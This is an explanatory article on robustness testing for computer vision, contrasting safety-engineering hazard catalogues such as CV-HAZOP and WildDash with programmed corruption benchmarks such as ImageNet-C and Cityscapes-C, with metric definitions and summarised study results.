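# Hazard catalogues and image corruption benchmarks as robustness tests for computer vision

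## The two kinds of test and what it means to predict a failure

Computer vision is the field of computer science concerned with extracting information from images and video. Driver-assistance systems, robots and medical software depend on it, but the images they receive are often dark, blurred, streaked with rain or washed out by sunlight. Robustness testing is meant to show how well a vision system works on such images before anyone relies on it.

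Robustness tests for computer vision come from two traditions. In safety engineering, experts consider everything between the light source and the software, list what could interfere with what the camera sees, and collect photographs that show these problems. Their list is called a hazard catalogue. In machine learning, researchers use a program to add noise, blur or artificial fog to clean test photographs at fixed strengths. The resulting set is called a corruption suite. Both groups want to predict failures on the road, but they disagree about which kind of test does so.

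### What the models do, and how testers score them

Most of the models in this dispute are neural networks, programs that learn from large numbers of labelled examples. The input is a grid of pixels, and the output depends on the task. In image classification, the model gives the whole picture one label, such as "car". In object detection, it draws a box around each object and labels the box. In semantic segmentation, it assigns each pixel a class from a fixed list (road, sidewalk, person, car and so on), and other software then uses the result to plan a path or avoid an obstacle (Zendel, 2023, *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*). Much of the evidence from road driving concerns segmentation.

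Accuracy is the share of answers that match the correct ones, which usually come from human annotators, and error is the share that don't. Accuracy is a reasonable score for classification, but it can be badly misleading for segmentation because some classes fill most of the picture and others hardly any of it.

Suppose a picture has 1,000 pixels, of which 960 show road and 40 show a pedestrian. A model that labels everything "road" has an accuracy of 96%, and has missed the pedestrian completely. Segmentation researchers therefore prefer intersection over union (IoU). For each class, they count the pixels that the model labelled correctly (true positives, TP), the pixels it wrongly gave to the class (false positives, FP) and the pixels of the class that it missed (false negatives, FN):

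IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

The all-road model has an IoU of 960/1,000 = 0.96 for road and 0/40 = 0 for pedestrian. The mean over classes, or mIoU, is 0.48. A second model finds 30 of the 40 pedestrian pixels and wrongly marks 10 road pixels as pedestrian. Its accuracy is 98%, barely better than the all-road model's 96%. Its pedestrian IoU is 30/50 = 0.6, its road IoU is 950/970 = 0.98, and its mIoU is 0.79. (Papers often multiply mIoU by 100.) Object detection uses a different measure, average precision, which is high when a model finds the objects in an image without drawing boxes where there are none.

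Even mIoU can barely reflect a serious failure, such as missing a pedestrian entirely in one image, because benchmarks usually sum pixel counts over all images before dividing.

### Why a good score on clean images is weak evidence

A test score describes performance on pictures like the ones in the test. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2018) showed in *WildDash* how little it can carry over to other pictures. Their dataset consists of dashcam frames from around the world, chosen for difficulties such as glare or a smeared windscreen. They trained one network on Cityscapes, a popular set of street scenes mostly from German cities, and another of the same design on a similar number of images from the more global Mapillary Vistas collection.

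On Cityscapes, the Cityscapes network reached an mIoU of 63.8 and the Mapillary network 44.8. On the WildDash benchmark, the Cityscapes network fell to 15.4, while the Mapillary network scored 27.4. Anyone who chose between them based on the clean Cityscapes images would have picked the network that did much worse on WildDash.

Bad viewing conditions explain only part of that drop, because the countries, roads and cameras were also unfamiliar to the Cityscapes network. A fairer comparison is between WildDash images with a given difficulty and WildDash images with little or none of it. For the strongest of the three networks in the study, the relative loss ranged from 3% to 47%, depending on the difficulty.

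More test images would help, but nobody can test every possible image. *CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, calculates that a small greyscale picture of 640 by 480 pixels can take about 10^739,811 different forms. Testers therefore have to select images, and hazard catalogues and corruption benchmarks use different methods of selection.

### Hazard analysis and image corruption

Hazard and operability analysis, or HAZOP, is a method from the chemical industry for identifying what could go wrong in a plant. A team divides the plant into parts and lists the parameters of each, such as flow, pressure and temperature for a pipe. It then applies a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than", to every parameter. For example, the experts might combine "no" with "flow", think of a blocked pipe, and trace what would follow. The routine is deliberately tedious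 because it makes people consider combinations they would not have thought of. In CV-HAZOP, Zendel and colleagues treated the whole path from light source to vision algorithm as the plant. Their entries are visual hazards, which are circumstances that can degrade the system's output. Zendel points out that "hazard" has a milder meaning here than in ordinary safety work. Sun in a lens spoils the data but could lead to injury only if the car acts on that data.

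An image corruption is a short program that degrades a clean picture. Gaussian noise shifts each pixel by a random amount, the brightness corruption makes the whole picture lighter, and defocus blur imitates a badly focused lens. The correct answer stays the same, so researchers can reuse the labels they already have. Because the clean and corrupted pictures show identical scenes, any difference in error must come from the corruption. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the fifteen standard corruptions, each at five severity levels. One of them simulates fog, but it may not affect a model the way real fog does.

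### A pedestrian against the sun

Suppose a car is heading into a low winter sun just after rain. A pedestrian is crossing ahead, almost in line with the sun. The road is wet, and the car's camera sits behind a dirty windscreen.

An analyst with a hazard catalogue would break this scene down into individual hazards. Each CV-HAZOP entry has a location (a stage on the path from light source to algorithm), a parameter and a guideword. The table lists entries that fit the scene, each with the most similar of the fifteen corruptions. The entry for dirt comes from the WildDash list, which puts windscreen smudges, raindrops and interior reflections in one group.

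| In the scene | Catalogue entry | Hazard | Nearest corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun in the camera's view | Light source, position, "in front of" | Overexposed patch, streaks, lens reflections | Brightness |
| Camera cuts its exposure because of the sun | Observer electronics, exposure, "less" | Pedestrian too dark, detail lost | Contrast, loosely |
| Shiny wet patches on dull asphalt | Object, reflectance, "as well as" | Glare disturbs recognition | None |
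| Nearby wet road acts as a mirror | Objects, reflectance, "close" | System takes the mirrored scene for real | None |
| Dirt on the windscreen | WildDash group "windscreen" | Parts of the view blocked or smeared | Frost or glass blur |

The last column overstates how closely the corruptions match the hazards. The brightness corruption lightens the entire picture, whereas a low sun wipes out one region and can leave the pedestrian next to it nearly black. Frost blends a random picture of ice crystals over the image, which somewhat resembles dirt, but not dirt with the sun shining through it. The suite has no corruption that resembles the upside-down reflection of a pedestrian in a wet road.

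One problem with the catalogue is that it splits a single camera picture into five entries, although the parts interact. For example, a film of dirt that is unnoticeable under cloud can cover the picture in white haze when sunlight hits it. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues had a related problem when sorting their images. They often could not tell which cause had produced a visible effect (blur may come from motion or bad focus), so they merged individual hazards into ten groups.

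### Three things "predict" can mean

A field failure here means a seriously wrong output in actual use, such as labelling a pedestrian as road, whether or not it leads to a crash. The claim that a test predicts field failures can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them.

One kind of prediction is ranking, where the model that does better on the test also does better on the road. A buyer choosing between two models needs only this ranking.

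A test can also predict the size of the loss. A manufacturer deciding whether to let a car drive itself into a low sun needs to know how much worse the model gets, which a ranking doesn't show. The WildDash website publishes such figures. For the three models in its summary table, interference from the windscreen lowers the score by 33% to 39%, unusual road coverage by 9% to 23%, and overexposure by 7% to 15%. (The score is panoptic quality, a measure related to mIoU that also checks whether the model tells individual objects apart.) WildDash presents each figure as the loss to expect on a similar image with the hazard present. The table has no figure for a dirty windscreen and a low sun together, and adding the separate losses would be a guess.

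Finally, predicting a failure can mean naming the kinds of failure that will occur. For example, the model may mistake the reflection for a second person or merge the dark figure with the background. Engineers need this information to fix the system or restrict where it operates, and they can't get it from a single score.

A test can do well in one of these senses and badly in another. For example, three models might score 70, 60 and 50 on corrupted images and 40, 35 and 30 on images of real bad weather. The corrupted-image scores rank the models correctly, but as forecasts of the real scores they are 20 to 30 points too high.

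Researchers usually express agreement between two tests as a correlation. The most common is the Pearson correlation, r. With x for each model's score on the artificial test, y for its score in real conditions, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages over all models:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The top of the fraction is large and positive when the models that are above average on one test are also above average on the other. The points lie exactly on a rising straight line if r is 1 and on a falling one if r is −1. If r is 0, there is no straight-line relation. The three imaginary models above have an r of exactly 1, so a high correlation does not guarantee an accurate forecast of losses.

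Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Spearman's version replaces each score with its rank and computes r on the ranks. The result can be very different from Pearson's. Suppose four models score 20, 60, 61 and 62 on corrupted images and 10, 42, 41 and 40 in real conditions. Pearson's r is above 0.99, because one very weak model sits far from the rest and largely determines the fitted line. Spearman's correlation is 0.2, because the order of the three good models is reversed, and those are the ones anybody would be choosing between. However, rank correlation treats a swap between two nearly equal models the same as a swap between two neighbours in the ranking that are far apart in quality. Both measures depend on which models the researchers included.

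### The main positions

Some argue that programmed corruptions are enough for comparing models. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, found a Pearson correlation of 0.76 between segmentation models' average scores on corrupted Cityscapes images and their scores on ACDC, a set of driving images from real night, rain, snow and fog. A linear fit therefore accounts for a little under 60% of the variation in the real scores. The researchers limit their conclusion to ranking models. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same conclusion from the same pair of datasets, in nearly the same words, so it adds little independent evidence. ACDC also does not include low sun as a condition, so the comparison does not cover the example of the pedestrian.

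The safety engineers hold that tests must be derived from hazards. Zendel and colleagues separate benchmarking, which ranks programs on a fixed dataset, from validation, which tries to show that a program does its job even in difficult circumstances. They consider benchmark datasets unsuitable for validation. In an article for *ERCIM News*, Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger hope to replace a million kilometres of test driving with "the right 100 km". *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (2022), from the University of York, also builds on guidewords, with a road vehicle as its worked example, and uses the results to guide both the system's design and its verification. In this approach, predicting a failure mainly means naming it. For example, a catalogue entry for mirrored scenes gives a tester reason to look for wet roads, whichever model ranks highest.

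*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) proposes combining the two kinds of test by using a hazard analysis to choose and scale the corruptions. It keeps only corruptions that correspond to an entry in CV-HAZOP, and sets their strength by experiments with about 2,000 people. Under its standard, a corruption that does not affect people's recognition of an image should not affect the model's either. A model can fail this standard even if it outranks every competitor.

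## The case for corruption suites: ImageNet-C and Cityscapes-C

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted into a thousand classes, and it was the main benchmark for image classification for most of the 2010s. Hendrycks and Dietterich used it to build ImageNet-C, the best-known corruption suite. They ran each of ImageNet's validation photographs, which models do not train on, through fifteen corruption programs at five strengths, producing 75 damaged versions of each photograph.

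*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* sorts the corruptions into four groups. Each group also has one extra corruption that researchers may use to tune a model before testing it.

| Group | Test corruptions | Spare |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
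| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most of the programs imitate something that can happen to a camera or a file. Shot noise occurs because light arrives in separate particles, and impulse noise can come from bit errors. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation, so no two photographs get the same fog. The severity levels range from barely noticeable to severe enough to ruin the image, but they have no physical units.

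ImageNet-C has a rule that researchers should test on its images and not train on them. A network trained on Gaussian noise will do well on Gaussian noise, but that is no evidence that it can handle kinds of damage it wasn't trained on. People can recognise their friends through a new Instagram filter without any practice, and Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure the same ability in networks. The rule permits other distortions in training, such as uniform noise, along with the usual cropping and mirroring.

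A companion set, ImageNet-P, tests whether a model's answers are stable. Each sequence has more than 30 frames, and the picture changes very slightly from one frame to the next, for example by tilting or by sliding one pixel sideways. The score is based on how often the model's answer flips between neighbouring frames. ResNet-18, a common network of the time, changed its answer 15.6% of the time when only the picture's scale changed.

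### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Fog usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so a plain average of errors would mix easy tests with hard ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide each model's error by the error of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Write E(f, s, c) for the share of pictures that model f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

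CE(f, c) = Σₛ E(f, s, c) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, s, c)

where both sums run over the five severity levels. The average of the fifteen corruption errors is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Papers usually multiply it by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 and lower is better.

If a model misclassifies 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of images at the five levels of fog, its errors add up to 250. AlexNet's average error on fog is 81.9%, so its five errors add up to 409.5. The model's corruption error on fog is 250/409.5, or 61%.

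Dividing by AlexNet's error also weights the corruptions, perhaps not in a way anyone would choose. AlexNet's error is only 56.5% under the brightness corruption, so an extra percentage point of error there raises the mCE about 1.45 times as much as an extra point on fog. Apart from that, all fifteen corruptions count equally. The paper's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world, but nobody had those frequencies.

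A model can have a low mCE simply because it makes few mistakes on any picture, clean or not. The relative corruption error removes the clean error first:

Relative CE(f, c) = Σₛ [E(f, s, c) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, s, c) − E(AlexNet, clean)]

If the imaginary model misclassifies 24% of clean images, the numerator is 250 − 5 × 24 = 130. AlexNet's clean error is 43.5%, so the denominator is 409.5 − 5 × 43.5 = 192, and the relative corruption error is 68%. The relative mCE is the average of the relative corruption errors for the fifteen corruptions.

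The two scores can move in opposite directions. ResNet-50 is much more accurate than AlexNet and gets only 23.9% of clean pictures wrong. Under JPEG compression its average error is about 47%, against 60.7% for AlexNet, so its corruption error is 77. But compression adds about 23 percentage points to ResNet-50's error and only 17 to AlexNet's, which gives ResNet-50 a relative corruption error of 132. Over all fifteen corruptions, ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 is clearly better than AlexNet's, but its relative mCE of 105.0 is slightly worse. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two networks. ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes on corrupted pictures mostly because it is more accurate overall.

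This comparison is slightly unfair to ResNet-50. AlexNet already misclassifies 43.5% of clean images, so its error can rise by at most 56.5 points, compared with 76.1 for ResNet-50. The relative score therefore favours weak models to some extent. The mCE is the better guide for someone who only cares how many mistakes a model makes on corrupted images. Later networks improved on both scores. ResNeXt-101, with a clean error of 21.0%, reached an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

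### Two test sets behind the name Cityscapes-C

ImageNet photographs usually show one main object rather than a street full of cars and pedestrians. In 2019, two groups applied the corruptions to the Cityscapes street scenes. The name Cityscapes-C can refer to either work, although their tasks, corruptions and scores differ.

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, adapted the fifteen corruptions to pictures of any size and applied them to three detection datasets: Cityscapes and two collections of everyday photographs, PASCAL VOC and COCO. With P for average precision, their scores are

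mPC = average of P over the 15 corruptions and 5 severity levels

rPC = mPC / P(clean)

The first score is the mean performance under corruption, and the second is the share of clean performance that remains under corruption. Neither uses a reference model, so both are easier to interpret than mCE.

Michaelis and colleagues found that image corruption reduced detectors to 30–60% of their clean performance across all three datasets, with the lowest results on street scenes. Faster R-CNN, a standard detector, kept 60% of its performance on PASCAL VOC, 50% on COCO and only 33% on Cityscapes, where its average precision dropped from 36.4 to 12.2. The researchers point to the many small objects in street scenes as an explanation.

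They also found that the amount of pixel change is a poor guide to the harm done. The detector performed fairly well under fog and brightness changes, which alter the whole picture but leave local structure intact. Impulse noise alters only a few pixels but severely degraded performance. Across corruptions, larger pixel changes were even associated with slightly better performance (correlation 0.45).

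The researchers made the network more robust with a simple change to its training data. They added a copy of each picture repainted in the style of a random painting, so that the network could rely less on surface texture. Average precision rose from 12.2 to 17.2 on corrupted Cityscapes images and barely changed on clean ones, from 36.4 to 36.3. None of the fifteen corruptions was in the training data. In tests on other driving images, the training also helped somewhat in real snow and at night.

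In *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, Kamann and Rother (2019) tested segmentation models on almost 400,000 corrupted images from Cityscapes, PASCAL VOC and ADE20K. They found the ImageNet-C programs useful but not realistic enough. They kept twelve of the fifteen corruptions, dropping zoom blur, elastic transformation and pixelation, then added ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions and three of their own, for a total of nineteen.

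Their noise model makes dark pixels noisier than bright ones, as in real cameras, whereas ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise is spread evenly over the picture. For lens blur, they used optical design software to compute how a lens smears a point of light, an effect that grows towards the edges of the picture. Their third addition is barrel distortion, which every camera lens produces to some degree.

The table gives mIoU on Cityscapes for three of the networks, averaged over severity levels. For noise, Kamann and Rother averaged only the three mildest levels because the effect was so severe. The first two columns show DeepLabv3+, a leading segmentation design of the time, without and with the Dense Prediction Cell, a component found by an automated search that maximised performance on clean images. The third shows GSCNN, a rival design that scored highest in the whole study on clean images.

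| Condition | DeepLabv3+ | With Dense Prediction Cell | GSCNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.6 | 78.8 | 80.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 14.9 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| Camera-like noise | 50.2 | 42.4 | 29.7 |
| Defocus blur | 60.9 | 59.4 | 58.4 |
| Realistic lens blur | 76.4 | 76.9 | 80.3 |
| JPEG compression | 40.2 | 32.0 | 12.0 |
| Brightness | 68.0 | 64.8 | 75.9 |
| Fog | 64.1 | 64.0 | 67.9 |
| Snow | 18.8 | 14.4 | 12.4 |

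The three networks score within about two points of each other on clean images, but their scores differ widely under noise and compression, where the network that does best on clean images does worst. An engineer who looked only at clean-image scores would probably add the Dense Prediction Cell, which raises the clean score by 0.2 points but halves the score under Gaussian noise.

The realistic corruptions are much milder than the standard ones. DeepLabv3+ loses 28 points under camera-like noise and 64 under Gaussian noise. This doesn't show that the standard suite exaggerates, because the two kinds of noise are not matched in strength, and that may explain the difference. The ranking of the networks is more informative. It is the same for both kinds of noise but reverses for blur. DeepLabv3+ is best under defocus blur and worst under realistic lens blur, probably because the lens blur is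 so weak that the networks keep their order from clean images.

Kamann and Rother also used a version of the relative score, with 1 − mIoU in place of the error. Within the DeepLabv3+ family, networks that did better on clean images usually lost relatively less on corrupted ones. Among the other designs, the relative loss did not improve with clean performance, much as Hendrycks and Dietterich had found for classification.

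### Why researchers test with programmed damage

Photographs from foggy days usually show different streets and traffic from photographs taken on clear days, so a lower score on them may not be due to the fog alone. A corruption suite avoids this problem because each clean picture is the control for its own damaged versions.

Reusing the labels also makes the suites very cheap to produce. Cityscapes has 500 validation images labelled by hand, pixel by pixel, and the standard suite turns them into 37,500 test images without further annotation. Real photographs of heavy snow or sandstorms are hard to find, and labelled ones are even harder to find.

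Because testing takes little effort, researchers can try many designs. Kamann and Rother trained more than a hundred variants of DeepLabv3+, changing one component at a time, and tested each on corrupted images, which let them trace the weakness under noise to the Dense Prediction Cell. A test drive in bad weather might show that a car's vision had failed, but it would be unlikely to identify the component responsible.

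A fixed set also stops researchers from choosing only the corruptions their method handles well. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried cleaning the images with a standard denoising program before passing them to ResNet-50. This helped with noise, so they would have reported a success if noise had been the only test. But it slightly blurred everything else, and the mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1.

The suite can also reveal differences between models that don't show up on clean images. DenseNet-121 makes more mistakes than ResNet-50 on clean photographs (25.6% against 23.9%) but fewer on corrupted ones (an mCE of 73.4 against 76.7). Results at the five severity levels can also distinguish models with the same average, since one may decline gradually while the other collapses at level 3.

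An image's original labels carry over to its corrupted version only if the object is still visible. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for steering a model's internal representation of images, leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object altogether. A wrong answer at that level may not reflect a weakness in the model. Lens distortion shifts objects within the image, so Kamann and Rother had to distort the labels as well.

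Repeating a test exactly takes some care, too. The published ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight JPEG artifacts. Researchers who apply the noise themselves can get different results.

Overall, this is a strong case for using the suites to compare models and find weak components, but a weaker one for using them to predict how models will perform in real conditions, since real fog may not affect images the way simulated fog does.

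### When training resembles the test

The rule against training on the test corruptions has a loophole. Most methods for making networks robust rely on data augmentation, which randomly alters the training pictures so that the network learns to ignore the alterations. Researchers avoid the fifteen test corruptions, but an alteration with another name may look much the same as one of them.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), by Hendrycks and others, defends the benchmark against the charge that its synthetic corruptions have little to do with the real world. It reports record results for a combination of two augmentation methods. AugMix overlays several altered copies of a picture, and DeepAugment passes pictures through an image-processing network while altering the network's internals. According to the paper, neither method uses any of the ImageNet-C corruptions. The combination also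 made the fewest errors on a set of real blurry photographs, so the gain extended beyond synthetic corruptions.

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that a test corruption can resemble a training augmentation even when the two have different names. In a small experiment, they trained networks on pictures made by overlaying shifted copies, then tested them on motion blur. The training data contained no motion blur, but the overlaid copies look like it, and these networks did far better than one trained without the augmentation. Networks trained on colour changes did not improve.

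To measure the resemblance, they describe each alteration t by the average shift that it causes in the last internal layer of a trained network:

f(t) = average over pictures x of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

Here f̂(x) is the list of numbers that the layer produces for picture x. They then take many random samples of an augmentation method and measure how close the best of them comes to the average of a corruption:

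MSD = minimum over samples a of ‖f(a) − average of f(c)‖

The minimum in "minimal sample distance" (MSD) matters because networks can learn from rare examples. In one test, a network did well on impulse noise even though only a tiny fraction of its training images contained it.

Mintun and colleagues computed this distance for 512 augmentation schemes on small images. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so networks tended to do better on a corruption when the augmentation looked more like it. Brightness was an exception, with a poor correlation.

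They then built an alternative suite, ImageNet-C-bar, from the ten of 30 new corruptions that were least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the strengths so that both suites would be about equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives plain error in percent, and "gain" is the improvement over the ordinary network.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on C-bar | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on C-bar |
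|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment + AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally robust. But Patch Gaussian adds squares of noise to the training images, and on a new suite of unfamiliar corruptions it loses nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix keeps more than half. Networks whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation showed no consistent drop, so the new suite is not simply harder.

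The objection is therefore sound, but it does not invalidate the benchmark. Some of the progress on ImageNet-C came from preparing models for its particular corruptions, and some was a real gain in robustness. The proportion varies by method and can't be determined from an ImageNet-C score alone. The four spare corruptions help little, because they resemble the other fifteen. Mintun and colleagues recommend holding back some dissimilar corruptions for a final check. They warn that a driving system could pass the usual benchmarks and then fail on something unlike them, such as glare.

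Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) followed the advice in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, testing their training method on both kinds of suite. They combined artificially generated pictures with the painting-style treatment and reached 93.5% accuracy on the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. On a harder set with 200 classes, the figure was 50.9%. These are the best results so far on those sets, but the tiny pictures are very different from the images a car's camera records.

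### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The networks of 2019 are now outdated. Current vision systems usually start from a backbone, a large general-purpose network trained on hundreds of millions of pictures or more, and add a small part for the task at hand. *DINOv3* (2025) compares several backbones on ImageNet-C. Each backbone stayed fixed, and only a simple classifier on top of it was trained, using clean ImageNet pictures.

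| Backbone | Accuracy on clean ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-C score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 19.6 |
| PEcore | 89.3 | 22.7 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 24.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 30.0 |

The comparison is unclear on whether these scores are plain errors or errors relative to AlexNet's. Either way, they are a large improvement on ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 and average plain error of about 61%.

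Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer measures what it should for large models. ImageNet contained few blurry or noisy pictures, so in 2019 the corruptions were new to the networks trained on it. Today's training sets come from the web, where blur, noise and compression are common. A search of LAION, one such set, quickly found pictures like those in all four groups of ImageNet-C. A high score could therefore mean that a model copes with unfamiliar corruptions, or only that it saw similar ones in training.

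Their replacement uses six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers. One large model sorted clean pictures into 16 broad classes with 99.8% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 45.2% on the mosaics and 24.6% on the stickers. After training on these exact distortions, it reached 80.6% and 67.4%, so most of the distorted pictures still contained enough information to be classified correctly.

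Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory, and the best models matched or beat the best participants. This result eases the worry that *LAION-C* raises, since the models did well on distortions that they had probably never seen. However, these distortions, such as mosaic tiles, are new because they resemble nothing in ordinary photographs, and a test of readiness for the road needs images that resemble what a car might encounter.

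How much this familiarity matters depends on the purpose of the test. If a manufacturer wants to know whether a model works in fog, it doesn't matter that the model has seen fog before, and it should have. Familiarity becomes a problem when someone takes a good score on fifteen familiar corruptions as evidence that the model will handle one that nobody thought of.

The older corruptions are still useful too. PEcore and SigLIP 2 score almost the same on clean images but differ by more than seven points on ImageNet-C. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of ordinary editing, including JPEG compression and brightness changes. They found that the models were generally not robust. The edits changed the models' internal representations of images and lowered accuracy on tasks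 that depend on them.

Researchers now also apply the mCE to models that answer questions about pictures. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) averages over 49 corruptions and uses a different reference model, so its scores are not comparable with the older ones. The best model on one set of questions, Qwen3-VL-30B, made 62.9% as many errors as the reference. An old problem with the score remains, because models with high accuracy on clean pictures tend to have a low mCE. The ranking changes when the score instead measures how much accuracy each model loses on corrupted pictures.

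Cityscapes-C scores are harder to compare across years because researchers keep changing the measure. For its main analysis, *SemSegBench & DetecBench* uses each model's worst result over the fifteen corruptions at a given severity, whereas the 2019 studies used averages. Across its 76 segmentation models and 61 detectors, performance on clean images has improved faster over time than robustness. Segmentation models with a transformer backbone hold up significantly better than those with older convolutional ones. InternImage, a convolutional design, holds up better than the other segmentation models but still drops considerably. *CORE-MTL* (2026), which proposes a training method for networks that estimate segmentation and depth together, reports results for contrast, defocus blur, fog and Gaussian noise separately. Separate results are more useful than an average for a driving system, because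 a good result under JPEG compression cannot make up for a bad one in fog.

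## The case for hazard catalogues: CV-HAZOP and WildDash

The fifteen standard corruptions in ImageNet-C are all changes that a short program can make to an image, and the way researchers built the benchmark doesn't show what it leaves out. Hazard analysts start from a list of dangers so that they can see such gaps.

The case for CV-HAZOP and WildDash rests on the difference between ranking and validation. A benchmark can rank programs fairly well even if most of its images are easy. Validation is a search for situations in which a particular program fails, so another easy image adds almost nothing. Suppose a test set has 990 ordinary street photographs and ten with a low sun. A program that fails only on the low-sun photographs passes 99% of the tests. If the testers add 10,000 more ordinary photographs and the program passes them all, its score rises to 99.9%, although it still fails on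 every low-sun photograph.

Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger therefore want to group images that pose the same challenge, such as all images with glare, and test a system on representatives of each group. Testers can then also judge a test set without running any model on it, by counting how many of the relevant hazards appear in its images. Each missing hazard is a rough description of a photograph they still need.

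One representative per class is not enough, because a neural network may cope with one picture of glare and fail on the next. The researchers accept this and would ideally like many images of each hazard at gradually increasing strength. A simple count also gives a rare hazard the same weight as a common one.

### From guideword to hazard

For CV-HAZOP, Zendel and colleagues divided the path from light source to algorithm into seven locations: light sources, the medium (such as air), single objects, groups of objects, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They filed each hazard under the location where it first causes a loss of information.

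Each location has its own parameters, 52 in total. The medium, for example, has five: transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. The team added ten guidewords for space and time, such as "in front of / behind" and "faster / slower", to the seven standard HAZOP guidewords. The 52 parameters and 17 guidewords give 884 combinations, which nine experts took a year to work through. Several people analysed each location separately and then compared their results.

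One of these combinations applies the guideword "in front of" to the position of a light source. The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* gives it two meanings. In the first, two lights stand in a row with the expected one at the back, so light falls on the wrong side of objects. In the second, the light source is in front of the camera and part of the scene. The camera may then point straight into the light, and entry 45 lists the resulting risk as overexposure of part of the image. For the same arrangement, the next three entries list reflections inside the optics, false rays, and blooming, where brightness spills into neighbouring pixels. For a car heading into a low sun, an analyst would add that a pedestrian close to the sun may disappear in the bright patch, so the tester knows to look for a photograph of that scene.

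Some combinations have several meanings and others have none ("close" and "remote" make no sense for camera electronics), and the 884 combinations produced 947 entries. Because the procedure is mechanical, it also produces entries that are irrelevant to driving. For example, applying "faster" to the position of a light source leads to relativistic effects and a Doppler shift. According to Zendel's dissertation, the published list has 1,470 entries, but it contains fewer separate hazards because some rows only refer to another row and a few contain just the word "MISSING".

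### The first test: stereo vision

A hazard can be plausible without mattering, so Zendel and colleagues tested their list, starting with stereo vision, which estimates distance with two cameras side by side. An algorithm looks for the same point in both pictures and measures how far it shifts between them. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones. Blank walls, reflections and repeating patterns make the matching point hard to find.

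Six experts went through the 947 entries. They rejected 552 as irrelevant to the task, could not judge 106 from the existing images, and kept 289. They then looked for these hazards in three popular test sets: two Middlebury collections of indoor scenes and KITTI, a collection recorded from a car.

| Test set | Image pairs | Pairs with marked hazards | Different hazards found | Share of the 289 |
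|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 19 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 17 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 62 | 76 | 26% |

Even KITTI, by far the largest and least controlled of the three datasets, contained only about a quarter of the relevant hazards. Many effects of multiple light sources, of the medium and of the sensor were missing from all three.

The experts drew outlines around the hazards they found, and the researchers then measured the errors of six algorithms in four kinds of region, or masks:

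- **Shape:** the outlined area.
- **Box:** a box of equal size, centred on the same spot.
- **Random:** a box of equal size in a random position.
- **All:** the whole picture except a strip along the left border.

A pixel counted as wrong if the measured shift was off by more than two pixels or if the algorithm gave no answer. The table shows the error in the outlined areas divided by the error over the whole picture.

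| Algorithm | Middlebury 2006 | Middlebury 2014 | KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 1.61 | 1.47 | 1.17 |
| Census | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.68 |
| SGBM | 1.95 | 1.67 | 1.84 |
| Cost-volume filtering | 1.60 | 1.76 | 1.29 |
| PatchMatch | 1.49 | 1.65 | 2.23 |
| SCAA | 1.15 | 1.97 | 1.05 |

All eighteen ratios are above 1, and they average about 1.6. The KITTI results are the most erratic because the dataset's correct distances come from a laser scanner, and reflective, transparent and very dark surfaces disturb lasers too. The scanner supplied distances for 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those in the outlined hazard areas.

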